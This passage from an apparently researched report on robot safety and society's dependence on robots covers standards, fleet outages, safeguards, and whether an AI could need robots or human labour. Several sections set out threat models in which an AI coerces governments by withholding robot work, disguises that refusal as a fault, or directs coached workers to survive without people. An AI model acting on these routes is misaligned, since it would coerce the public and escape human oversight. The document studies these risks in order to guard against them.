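| ISO 25785-1, balancing robots | Committee draft in June 2026 | Homes and public places |
| ISO 13482, revised edition | Final approval stage in June 2026 | Industrial sites |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Machines already on the market, and detailed AI requirements |
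| US restriction on foreign-made robots | In effect since 28 July 2026 | Models already approved, and all American-made robots |

The American restriction does little about the robots people already have. An FCC fact sheet, FCC (2026), confirms that owners may keep using them, shops may keep selling models approved earlier, and federal agencies may still buy foreign robots. FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) also lets makers keep sending software updates to approved models until at least 1 January 2029. This is sensible because robots without security patches would soon be easy to hack, but a foreign maker could also take control of the robots most easily through those updates.

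The restriction also depends on where a robot is made, which is a poor guide to its security. An American robot with a weak password system remains legal. The FCC has proposed cutting the number of foreign robots a company can import for research from 4,000 to 40, which might make it harder for American researchers to find flaws in new Chinese models. The stronger argument for the restriction is that it keeps a rival government from gaining legal power over a large future fleet. Chan (2026), in *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*, quotes an analyst who expects the restriction to protect American makers from competition without materially slowing China's development of humanoids.

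Some members of Congress want to write similar measures into law. Senators Cassidy and Coons (2025) introduced a bill on humanoids from certain countries. In June 2026, House members introduced the GUARD Act, which would require security agencies to review humanoids and four-legged robots from China and other countries, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Many parties can command a robot, so it is unclear who would pay for an injury. Barez asks whether blame would fall on the person who gave the order, the company that built the body or the company that trained the AI. Product liability law may apply, but courts have not tested it on robots like these. Barez expects companies to favour quick deployment over careful safety work until regulators assign responsibility.

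### What the lower layers cannot detect

A robot's fast control layers are usually deterministic, and they can prevent some of the harm a bad planner would cause. If a language model sends an arm a command to swing at full speed towards someone's head, a working speed limit and protected zone will stop it, however the model produced the command.

A safety layer that receives only joint angles, speeds and forces can't distinguish a harmful movement from a harmless one with the same readings, so it has to allow both or block both. Barez gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle, where the tilt and flow are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

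More sensors would only partly solve the kettle problem. A rule against tilting a container near a person would protect the child, but it would also stop the robot filling a mug that somebody was holding or helping a patient to drink. To allow these tasks, the robot would have to recognise hot water, a hand and a mug, and work out what the person wanted. That probably requires a neural network, so the safety function would again depend on the AI being right.

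Other harmful acts happen with nobody nearby. Closing a valve, unplugging a freezer full of vaccines or leaving a gate open takes little force and no speed. An owner could ban robots from the pump room, but a maintenance robot has to go in. Limits on a single robot also don't account for what the others are doing. Fifty robots could each stop gently, within their limits, and together block a hospital corridor.

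Containment therefore works best for robots with narrow jobs. Digit carries totes between fixed points behind a barrier, so a bad planner could do little except drop them, misplace them or stop work. A home robot that can cook, clean and give medicine is allowed many more movements that could be used to cause harm. Vermeer and colleagues' preference for specialised robots makes sense for this reason.

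A separate AI model could check each plan for harmful purposes. Perlo and colleagues cite research on "robot constitutions", written rules that guide a robot's behaviour. Such a checker can take context into account, but people may be able to mislead it as they misled the robots in Barez's tests. It may also approve a plan that the motion policy then doesn't follow, as happened with π0.5 in the Nanyang experiment. It could usefully supplement fixed limits on force and speed but shouldn't replace them.

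Limiting how quickly updates reach the whole fleet would also reduce the harm from a bad one. A maker with 10,000 robots could update 100 of them on the first day and wait before updating the rest, so that a faulty or malicious update would at first reach only 1% of the fleet. This helps only if the waiting period is built into the robots, since an intruder with the maker's keys would skip a voluntary delay. The delay would also slow urgent security patches.

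### Tests for a sufficient safeguard

A good test of the lower layers would assume that everything above them had already failed. Testers would take control of the language model, the motion policy, the fleet account and the update channel, then try to make the robot break a speed, force or zone limit, with instrumented dummies in place of people. A single success would show that the limit depended on something an attacker could change.

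A pass would be harder to interpret. Designers of robot safety circuits commonly aim for less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, they would need about three million hours without a failure, or a thousand robots running nonstop for four months. In practice, they calculate the rate from the known failure rates of relays and processors, and check the result by deliberately causing faults. No such calculation exists for a neural network that keeps a humanoid upright, so the network would need far more testing. Failure rates also don't predict attacks, because an intruder looks for cases the designers missed.

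Balancing robots need their own emergency-stop test. A group from the engineering association IEEE wants standard measures of stability, test methods and rules for how a robot should behave when it falls, according to The Robot Report. Testers could trigger the emergency stop at random moments while a humanoid walked, turned, climbed stairs and carried its heaviest load, then repeat the test with the power cut completely. They would record how far each part of the robot landed from where it stopped and how hard it hit. If the worst fall reached two metres, people would have to stay more than two metres away, or the robot would need a different way to stop.

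Testing whether a safeguard can recognize harmful purposes would require pairs of tasks in which the robot makes nearly the same movement, once for a harmless purpose and once for a harmful one. For example, one task might be to close a valve before a repair, and the other to close it while the cooling system needs water. A safeguard based only on force and speed would block the same share of harmful and harmless tasks. A better one would block nearly all the harmful tasks and allow nearly all the harmless ones. Allowing harmless tasks matters because owners would soon switch off a safeguard that blocked a third of ordinary work.

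The pairs would have to be new to the robot's developers, and some testers should know how the safeguard works and try to bypass it. A robot that passed the tests of its physical limits but failed this test could still do useful work if it stayed behind a barrier and was limited to a short list of permitted jobs, as most factory humanoids are today. It would not be ready to work unsupervised in a kitchen, a hospital ward or a pump room.

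## Critical services that depend on robots

A robot that obeys every speed and force limit can still endanger people if it stops working. Critical services, such as power, water, hospitals and food supply, are those whose loss soon endangers lives or stops other services. Whoever controls the robots in a critical service also controls the service if it can't do without their work and nobody else could take over in time. For example, if robots delivered all the medicines in a large hospital, anyone who could stop them would have power over the patients, even if no robot could hurt a person.

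### Four tests of dependence

Four questions show whether a service depends on its robots:

1. What share of the essential work do robots do?
2. How soon could people take over? They would need training, tools and a building they can work in.
3. How many of the robots share one point of failure, such as a software update, a fleet account or a team of remote operators?
4. How long can the service wait before people come to harm?

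A simple formula combines the answers:

capacity left = 1 − s × f + r

Here s is the share of essential work that robots do, f is the fraction of that robot work that a single failure would stop, and r is the share of all essential work that people have taken over by the time the service can wait no longer. Suppose robots make 60% of a hospital's deliveries, all on one system, and patients are at risk if fewer than 80% arrive. If the system fails, 40% of deliveries continue, so people have to take over another 40% in time. The hospital depends on its robots if patients can wait four hours but finding enough porters would take two days.

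A service can use robots heavily without depending on them. Cincinnati uses drones to inspect bridges and roads, which the consultancy Deloitte says reduces months of analysis to minutes. If the drones stopped flying, the city could send out inspectors instead. But if those inspectors retire and nobody replaces them, the city will become more dependent on the drones, even if it never adds another one.

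### Six services in 2026

On power grids, robots mostly look for faults, while people still replace transformers and reconnect lines after storms. Naturgy, a Spanish gas and electricity company, uses drones for inspection. Its chief data officer, Rafael Blesa, told Deloitte in May 2025 that he expected robots to do physical work within three to four years. Routine inspection can wait for weeks, but a hospital running on backup power may need its line repaired within hours. If Blesa is right, a grid could quickly come to depend on robots for urgent repairs. However, repair is one of the jobs robots do worst, so his timeline looks optimistic.

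Some hospitals use wheeled robots to carry linen, meals and medicines. Porters still make many deliveries, pharmacists check prescriptions, and nurses give patients their medicines. Companies are also developing autonomous X-ray and ultrasound machines, and one is testing humanoids that support patients during rehabilitation exercises. Some Chinese pharmacies already have no staff on site. 杨 reports that Galbot, a Chinese humanoid maker, works with the delivery company Meituan on automated pharmacies, and that unstaffed shops are also used to collect training data. An unstaffed pharmacy can't switch to manual work until somebody arrives, but its customers can usually go elsewhere. The risk would be much greater if a chain closed every staffed pharmacy in a town.

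Some grocery warehouses are close to depending on robots. The robots run on a grid above tall stacks of crates and bring food to people who pack the orders. There are no aisles, so workers can't fetch the food themselves. In July 2021, three robots collided and started a fire at one such warehouse in south-east London, and the grocer Ocado had to cancel orders, though its customers could still go to a supermarket. Shared software could spread a failure much further. Amazon uses one AI model, DeepFleet, to coordinate robots across its whole warehouse network and expects it to make their travel 10% more efficient. DeepFleet is a single point of failure for that network unless each building can also direct its robots without it.

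The most automated port terminals, such as those in Rotterdam and Shanghai, use driverless vehicles to carry containers and automatic cranes to stack them. People still supervise the cranes that unload ships, secure containers on deck and repair the equipment. A central computer system directs the yard, and some of the vehicles have no cab, so workers couldn't get in and drive them if that system failed. Computer failures can stop less automated terminals too. In 2017, malware called NotPetya crippled computers at the shipping company Maersk and stopped work at several of its terminals, including some with human drivers.

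Water supply and data centres depend on robots much less. Water companies send camera robots through pipes, but people repair burst mains, deliver chemicals and, when automatic controls fail, turn valves by hand. In data centres, robots patrol some halls and fetch backup tapes, while technicians replace failed servers and cables. Technicians can often leave a failed server for weeks because software moves its work to another one, but they may have only minutes to respond to a cooling failure.

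| Work | Share robots do | Time for people to take over | Reach of one failure | How long it can wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid inspection | Growing | Days | One drone fleet | Weeks |
| Grid repair | Almost none | People already do it | No shared robot failure yet | Hours |
| Hospital deliveries | Small in most hospitals | Minutes to hours | One building | Minutes for urgent medicines |
| Moving food in an automated warehouse | Most of it | Days or longer | One building or a whole network | A few days |
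| Moving containers in an automated terminal | Most of it | Days to weeks | One terminal or a whole company | Days for most cargo |
| Water repairs | Almost none | People already do it | No shared robot failure yet | About a day, if tanks are full |
| Data-centre maintenance | Almost none | People already do it | No shared robot failure yet | Minutes to weeks |

These are rough judgements, and individual sites vary a lot. Automated warehouses and terminals score worst, and both use specialised machines rather than humanoids. Even there, if one fails, other shops or ports can usually cover for it. Stopping the robots in any of these services today would cost a lot of money but would probably kill few people, if any.

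### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

Robotaxis are not yet a critical service in any American city, but they provide the best evidence of what happens when much of a fleet fails at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation caused a power cut that affected about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars blocked junctions while they waited for checks by remote staff. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company had added the remote checks early in its deployment, out of caution.

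KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. That ratio can work on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at the same time. But if 30 operators are on duty, each answering one request a minute, and requests jump to 60 a minute, 300 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the last in line waits another ten.

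City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Other accounts reported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, which can't be right if the San Francisco fleet has only 800 to 1,000 cars, as Gioino (2026) reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*. With a fleet that size, some cars must have stopped more than once. People had to retrieve more than 60 of the cars by hand.

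The worst effects fell on people who weren't using Waymo. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the Waymo hotline meant for such problems. The four tests would not have detected this harm because they measure only what a city loses when robots stop working and don't account for stopped robots blocking the road.

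Waymo announced a little after 7 p.m. that it had suspended rides across San Francisco. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in groups. Mission Local (2025) reports that the fleet was back on Sunday afternoon, while Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) says service resumed that evening. Either way, riders went without it for about a day. The city clearly did not depend on Waymo. Riders still had taxis, Uber, Lyft and buses, though stalled robotaxis delayed some of the buses, and the city had asked people to stay at home.

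In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that if the mobile networks had failed too, the cars could not have received any remote help. He also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may need to free them in a particular order. A system that treats each car separately could do this badly. The cars' shared software spread the original problem, but it has also since let Waymo send the whole fleet an update with information about power cuts, so that cars can cross dark junctions more decisively.

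### One fault, one order and a whole fleet

A similar failure happened in China without a power cut. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service began stopping on roads in Wuhan. More than 100 stalled, some on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) says a suspected system failure triggered the cars' safety stops. Stopping is usually sensible for one faulty car, but a hundred cars stopping in traffic together create a new danger. Police reported no injuries.

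The official response lasted far longer than the fault. By late April, authorities had suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan while they investigated. They had also stopped issuing new permits to any driverless-car company in the country, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Rivals could keep their existing cars but couldn't add more, so even a city that used several companies would have had to pause its plans to expand.

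Waymo's freeway service has stopped twice, for related reasons. The first pause came in May 2026, after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. According to Talk 650 KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026), the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars with the same fault, and freeway rides gradually returned from late July. On 5 November, three cars entered another construction closure, on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

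California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. The order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 areas and stopped them in all five. Rides on city streets continued, and Waymo kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. On 18 November, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reported that regulators had given no timeline for a return.

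The first freeway pause lasted about two months, and a week after the order for the second, it had no end date. Passengers could take a slower Waymo trip on city streets or find a human driver. Waymo had offered freeway rides in California for only a year, so few people had given up the alternatives. That also made it easy for regulators to stop the service, which they did six days after the cars entered the closure. The decision would have been much harder if half of a hospital's nurses had relied on those rides to get to work.

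### Outage, withdrawal and attack

The outages in San Francisco and Wuhan were accidental. Both companies wanted to get their cars moving again, and their engineers knew their systems better than anyone else.

Deliberate withdrawal is different because the people best able to restore the service are the ones who stopped it. In June 2025, protesters in Los Angeles burned at least six Waymo cars. Waymo suspended service downtown and also paused service during later protests. It had good reason to protect its cars and passengers, but the episode shows that one company can decide which district loses a service and when. Makers, cloud providers and governments can also stop a fleet. A company or government with worse motives could demand a favour before restoring service.

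An attacker could also use the robots against the people they serve. Vermeer and colleagues consider cars hijacked with families inside and household robots that intimidate or assault their owners. Such an attack would probably also cause an outage, because owners would have to keep similar robots switched off, including those doing essential work, until somebody found the flaw. Vermeer and colleagues expect that restoring trust would take a massive effort.

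The evidence for these three harms is uneven. Accidental outages have already delayed emergency crews. Companies have deliberately withdrawn robot services, but only in limited ways and for understandable reasons. Attacks on the scale RAND describes remain hypothetical.

### Bargaining power without an attack

An AI or a small group that controlled enough robots might be able to coerce a government without attacking anyone. It could refuse to run the robots until the government gave it money, legal protection or more control. It could also disguise the refusal as a technical fault, which would make the refusal hard to punish. This argument has four premises: the robots do essential work, one party can stop them all, people can't replace them in time, and that party can keep control while others try to take it back.

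Workers can exert power without violence by withdrawing their work. In October 2024, dockworkers closed ports on the US East and Gulf coasts for three days and won a tentative pay rise of 62% over six years. But when about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, the government dismissed more than 11,000 of them. It kept many flights running with supervisors, military staff and controllers who had stayed at work. The controllers did essential work, but the government could replace enough of them to refuse their demands.

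A rough formula shows how much the replacement time matters:

most a threat is worth = L × (T − W)

L is the cost of each day without the service, T is the number of days people need to take over, and W is the number of days the service can wait. Suppose a port closure costs $100 million a day, local shops have two days' stock, and crews need ten days to get the port working. The government could save up to $800 million by giving in. If crews needed only three days, it could save at most $100 million, and if they needed two, it would save nothing. The formula leaves out the harm of encouraging more threats, which is a reason to refuse even when T is large. It also works badly when people would die, because governments might then give in almost at once.

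Some of the argument's premises already hold in places. Waymo's freeway pause shows that one company can stop part of a service in five areas at once, and robots do most of the moving in the most automated warehouses and terminals. But in the other services, people could soon take over most essential work if the robots stopped, mainly because people still do it. Critical services therefore do not yet face the danger the argument describes, though it could develop.

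Keeping control would probably be the hardest part, because robots are physical property in places the police can enter, and a government can arrest a company's managers or seize its accounts. Seizing the robots doesn't provide the software keys needed to run them, though, and a foreign supplier or an AI on foreign servers would be harder to pressure. Delay usually weakens whoever is refusing service, because each day gives people more reason to train replacements and buy different machines. A threat that worked once would therefore be weaker the next time.

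The controller might not have to make a threat. If a city couldn't function without a fleet, its officials might overlook safety problems because suspending the fleet would be too disruptive. This seems more likely than open blackmail, and it could happen with an ordinary company with no hostile aims.

### The case that robots make services safer

The human alternative to a robot service may be short-staffed, although critics of automation often compare robots with a fully staffed service. Deloitte notes that health care faces staff shortages worldwide. Illness and strikes can also remove many human workers at once. Blesa wants robots to do grid work that involves high voltages and open gas pipes because he thinks they could save lives. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, so sending its passengers back to human drivers would probably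 lead to more of these crashes.

Robots can also help people whom the existing service fails. In 2024, Detroit started a free shuttle for older and disabled residents who had trouble using ordinary public transport. It had three self-driving vehicles, each with a trained safety operator on board, and served 110 stops. If the shuttle stopped, its passengers would have the same transport options as before it started, so the risk of losing it is a poor reason not to offer it.

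This case is strong when robots add to the staff and much weaker when they replace staff. Suppose a hospital needs ten porters but can hire only seven, so it completes 70% of its deliveries. Robots that do the other 30% bring it up to 100%, and if they fail, the hospital is back at 70%. Now suppose managers cut the staff to four porters and have robots do 60% of the work. The hospital still completes every delivery on a normal day, but a robot failure leaves it with only 40%, even if the robots are identical to those in the first example.

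### Manual fallback, mixed suppliers and local control

Keeping people trained to do the work protects against all three harms, because they can take over whether the robots have failed, been withdrawn or become dangerous. The hospital with four porters could keep the other six for about $300,000 a year at $50,000 each, but that would cancel most of the savings from automation. It could instead train 20 other employees and have each practise deliveries for one shift a month, which would take 1,920 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. Those employees would have to leave their own work in an emergency, so this plan suits an outage of hours better than one of weeks.

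Skills fade without practice. Smith notes that a federal advisory committee recommended studying how a loss of skills or labour would affect evacuations. If many residents had stopped driving and a wildfire approached, the city would have only hours to find drivers. Regular drills with the robots switched off would show how long people need to take over, which is often the hardest of the four tests to assess without a trial.

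People also need to reach whoever runs the robots. Since July 2026, California law has required driverless-car companies to connect emergency workers to a human operator within 30 seconds, far less than the 53 minutes on hold. To meet this standard during a citywide emergency, a company would have to pay staff who have little to do on most days, or find a way to call in more very quickly.

Buying robots from several suppliers limits how much one failure can stop. If two companies each did 30% of the hospital's deliveries, a failure at one would leave 70% of capacity, and people would have to cover another 10% instead of 40%. But Deloitte warns that robots from different makers often use incompatible systems, which can cause accidents, congestion and downtime. The hospital would also need two sets of spare parts and two kinds of training. Having two suppliers would help little if both used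 the same cloud model or mobile network.

Local control lets a city, hospital or port command the robots without going through the maker. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes a limited version, in which emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars. Cars already inside have to leave, and no more may enter. San Francisco officials also wanted to connect their warnings about emergency areas to Waymo's software, but the company would not commit to this at a hearing in March 2026.

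If robots stop working, their owner needs to be able to run them without the maker's servers, and needs the software keys and staff who know how to use them. The power to send robots away doesn't help in this case. Onboard computing makes independent operation easier but raises the price of each robot. Local staff may also install security updates late, and each extra account that can control the fleet gives intruders another target.

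| Measure | Accidental outage | Deliberate withdrawal | Attack using the robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual fallback | Works if staff practise | Works if staff can keep going for weeks | Restores the service once the robots are off |
| Mixed suppliers | Works if they share no vital part | Works unless one government can order them all to stop | Limits how many robots one flaw affects |
| Local control | Works if the fault is in the cloud or the network | Works if the robots can run without the maker | Can help stop them, but adds a way in |

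Manual fallback is the best place to start for a service that can wait only a few hours, because it doesn't require anyone to predict what will go wrong. Adding it to a warehouse with no aisles is expensive once the warehouse has opened, so the owner would have to decide before construction whether to pay for space for people to work or rely on other warehouses with enough spare stock and staff to cover for it.

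## Whether an AI would need robots or could rely on people

Hospital staff who could take over from failed robots could also do physical work for an AI that persuaded, paid or forced them to. Whether an AI needs robots therefore depends on what it is trying to do.

| Aim | Physical work it takes | Could people do all of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Influence events | A few jobs, or none | Yes |
| Hold power while people remain | Most of what the economy does now | Yes, if enough of them cooperate |
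| Survive without people | Everything from mining to repairs | No, so the AI needs robots or some other machines |

### Influencing events

An AI can influence events through text alone when people act on its advice. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, warns that people may approve a confident recommendation without properly checking it.

An AI can also hire someone. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that this gives an AI agent the person's physical abilities, such as driving and moving objects. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets software agents search for workers, post tasks and release payments. The company now claims more than 787,000 profiles on its page *Hire humans for any task*.

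*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 tasks publicly listed on a hiring site one day in February 2026. A third were posted through channels meant for software, and the median pay was $25 per worker. A person could have been behind any of those posts, so they don't prove that an AI was acting on its own. Workers couldn't tell either, because the site labelled almost every poster "human".

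The marketplace is weak evidence that AI can get much physical work done. Workers could do nearly 92% of the tasks from anywhere, and only about 25 required someone in a particular place. Of the 37 tasks marked complete, 35 had no record of a worker filling them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* found no general system for recruiting, paying and checking human work across organisations.

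An AI can also employ people for longer periods. Andon Labs, the company behind the Butter-Bench test, put an AI agent called Luna in charge of a San Francisco shop, and Luna hired two full-time workers. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) says Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote and needed a reminder. An incident record, *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (OECD, 2026), says the shop also lost a significant amount of money. Luna hired and fired people without robots, but its authority came from a company that had agreed to carry out its decisions.

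### Turchin's argument about surviving without people

Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, argues, as Cotra does, that an AI would need machines to keep itself running before it killed everyone. He assumes that nanotechnology and vastly superhuman intelligence are impossible, so that his argument doesn't depend on either. Under those assumptions, the AI would have to take power in one country, build robots that build more robots, and wait to attack until the robots could replace everybody.

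Turchin thinks the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of today's world economy, with chip plants as the hardest part. It would be difficult to hide, so people might discover and attack it before it was finished. He suggests building the robot infrastructure might take about a year. That looks much too fast, since Binder estimates that physical output would double about once a year at best, even after full automation.

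Michael Vermeer of RAND, who is much more sceptical about extinction, sets a similar condition. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he lists four things an AI would need: the objective of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to survive without humans.

Turchin's argument doesn't cover an AI that is indifferent to its own survival, and it leaves open how many robots would be enough. Some people have suggested that a few could keep running on salvaged equipment, since solar panels last for decades and a world without people would have plenty of spare parts. But each robot built from scrap would probably be less precise than the one that built it, and nobody has shown that scavenging robots could restart chip production. Turchin agreed that a single robot would be unlikely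 to succeed.

### Holding power with people's help

One reply to Turchin is that an AI wouldn't need robots to rule, because people already follow instructions from computers. For example, when a police database shows an arrest warrant, officers arrest the person. But officers trust the database because its warrants come from courts, and they might stop trusting it if they learned that an AI had invented one. The AI would have to hide its role or keep the support of a government that people obeyed. Turchin accepts that an AI could rule by paying people, and says he was considering only the case where it kills them.

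Another reply is that the AI wouldn't have to build its robots in secret. Companies would willingly build, buy and sell them, and people would do whatever the robots still couldn't. The robot economy might eventually outbid people for land, security and political influence, so that people lost control more by being priced out than by losing a war. This seriously weakens Turchin's hope that people would attack the robots in time, since makers already sell humanoids openly and a government would have little reason to bomb a profitable factory.

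The Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that taking control of a country usually requires killing very few of its people. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. But Germany also had soldiers there to enforce the surrender, and an AI with no robots would need people to do that.

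The people an AI relied on would have some power over it, as taxpayers and soldiers have over a state. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," the computer scientist David Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours, which publishes interviews about AI risk.

### People with cameras and earpieces

In AI-directed labour, people carry out a model's instructions while it monitors the work. A worker wears a camera and an earpiece. The model uses the camera's pictures to choose the next step, then gives a spoken instruction, such as "turn the valve on your left until it stops". The worker turns the valve, and new pictures show the model the result.

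An AI directing a person works much like a robot's control loop, with the person replacing the motion policy and everything below it. The person supplies the balance, touch and quick corrections that are hardest for robots. Delay also matters less, because a person can stand and wait five seconds for the next instruction, while a five-second wait between motor commands would topple a legged robot.

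Software already directs some of the physical work people do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that software in ride-hailing and logistics assigns people's tasks, puts them in order and measures their performance. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes a system that films a novice's hands at a laboratory bench, guides each step and catches mistakes early. In the scenario Rodriguez reports, Kokotajlo imagines superintelligent AI coaching unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone before robots take over.

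*The Industrial Explosion* breaks its estimate of a tenfold rise in physical output into three parts. Better instructions would make each worker about twice as productive, better organisation would triple output, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double the workforce. Together these multiply to twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round to ten. Only the first two reduce the number of people needed for a given output, by a factor of about six. If AI needed 30 million people today, it would still need 5 million after those two improvements.

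An AI could tell a worker through an earpiece which pipe to weld, but it couldn't supply the manual skill, which takes practice. The AI would also have to keep track of everyone it directed. When about 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to an Andon Labs agent, it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't, according to Lichtenberg. Coordinating a mine is much harder, although later models may do better.

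The cameras could also help make the workers unnecessary. Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* describes a project that uses wearable sensors to record repair work and train robots. If robots learned to do repairs from recordings like these, the work people did under AI direction would shorten the time that AI needed them.

### Thousands of people or many millions

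Cotra and Lee agree on more of this question than their forecasts suggest. Cotra asked whether an AI population could survive by using human workers with cameras and earpieces, long before robots could replace them. Lee thinks it could and that, if people were willing, an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He called this a theoretical possibility and hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

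Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people an AI would need. Cotra imagines millions of robots doing most of the work and perhaps only thousands of people doing the rest. Lee first suggested tens of millions of people, then said he didn't know whether it was millions or hundreds of millions, only that it was more than thousands. He argues that people would be needed for the scattered jobs that robots can't quite finish.

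This disagreement depends on how often each site needs a person. Keeping one person at a site around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each to cover the 168 hours in a week. Five thousand people could therefore staff only about 1,200 sites, surely far fewer than the mines, factories, power stations and substations that AI relies on. But if each site needed only one day's visit a month, and travel took no time, one person could cover about 20 sites and 5,000 people could cover 100,000. Thousands of people might be enough if robots could keep working until the next visit, but Lee is probably right if a breakdown at any hour stops production.

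### Why the number matters

Cotra would track AI's dependence on people by asking how many could die without affecting the AI systems. She guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people, and a rough calculation gives a similar number. If the world spends $1 trillion a year on AI's chips, buildings and power, and every $50,000 of that supports one full-time worker somewhere in the supply chain, the spending supports 20 million workers. The true number would be lower if much of the money became profit for companies with few staff.

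The same figure shows why she worries about the number of workers needed falling to thousands. An AI that needed 20 million workers would have to win over or coerce one person in every 400 worldwide. If it needed 5,000, the share would be one in 1.6 million, and the AI might find that many people who were willing or whom it could threaten. They would have to be in the right places, but their existing skills would matter less because the AI would direct their work.

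A small group would also be easier for a government to protect, move or arrest. This would help only if the government knew who they were and the AI couldn't quickly coach replacements. The number of people who could do the work therefore matters as much as the number doing it. Ten thousand workers could bargain with an AI if they were irreplaceable specialists, but they would have little leverage if anyone coached through an earpiece could replace them.

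### From the quartz mine to the data centre

The supply chain for AI's hardware begins with miners who dig up very pure quartz. Other workers turn the quartz into silicon in furnaces, purify it, grow it into large crystals and slice those into wafers. A chip plant prints and etches circuits onto the wafers, which takes specialised machines, gases, clean water and steady electricity. Other factories package the chips and assemble them into servers.

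Builders then put up the data centre, electricians connect it to the grid, and technicians repair its cooling system. Power stations need spare parts and often fuel, and somebody has to repair the power lines after a storm. The supply chain is also circular, because the mine needs electricity and trucks, the trucks contain chips, and the power lines need metal from other mines.

How much of this chain an AI needs depends on how long the AI has to last. Existing chips can run for years without a new chip plant. If 5% of them failed each year, about 60% would still work after ten years. Electricity is far more urgent, since a data centre's backup supply usually lasts hours or days.

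| Goal | Where the AI would need workers |
|---|---|
| Run for a month | Power stations, fuel supply, the grid and data centres |
| Run for decades | Also chip plants, mines and the makers of their machines |
| Keep growing | Also construction, new mines and new power stations |

### What a study would have to count

A researcher could start with input-output tables like those Binder used. Multiplying the output AI needs from each industry by the workers that industry employs per dollar of output, then adding up the results, would give an estimate of the people who work for AI now. That is different from the number it couldn't do without. A study of the second number would have to settle several things:

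- **The goal.** How many AI systems must keep running, for how long, and do they have to grow?
- **The acceptable loss.** A chip plant with half its staff might still make some chips, so the study needs a threshold, such as 90% of current output.
- **Indirect workers.** These include the people who make the chip plant's machines, and the farmers and doctors who keep its workers alive.
- **Shared services.** A power station may supply both a data centre and a city. Counting only the data centre's share of the staff would be misleading if the station needed most of its crew to run at all.
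- **Substitutes.** Robots, stockpiles or a simpler way of making chips could remove some jobs.
- **Skill and place.** The study should record who else could do each job with AI instructions, how long they would need to learn it and how far away they are.

In a Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra proposes measuring automation by how much output an industry would lose if its people disappeared. She says every major industry today would lose all of it. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could produce at least something by themselves. That is a much weaker standard than running today's AI at full strength, so two studies using these different standards could give very different dates for independence even if they agreed on every fact.

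*The Delegation Divide* (2026) could serve as a model for the task-by-task part of a study of AI's physical dependence. It rates 18,796 task descriptions across 433 occupations by how much of each task an AI agent could take over, and weights the results by world employment. Half the tasks reached at least partial delegation, but only 2.4% reached the top level. The gap matters because a job that is 95% automated still needs a person. But the ratings are judgements by AI models, which rated manual work lowest. The study would also need people to visit mines and power stations and, where it was safe, run some shifts with fewer staff and measure how output changed.

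The study should also look for the smallest group whose refusal to work would stop the chain. Suppose only 3,000 engineers could keep the most advanced chipmaking machines working. They could halt the production of new chips, even if AI depended on 20 million people in total. To keep growing, an AI would have to persuade those engineers to work, or learn enough of their work to teach it to others.
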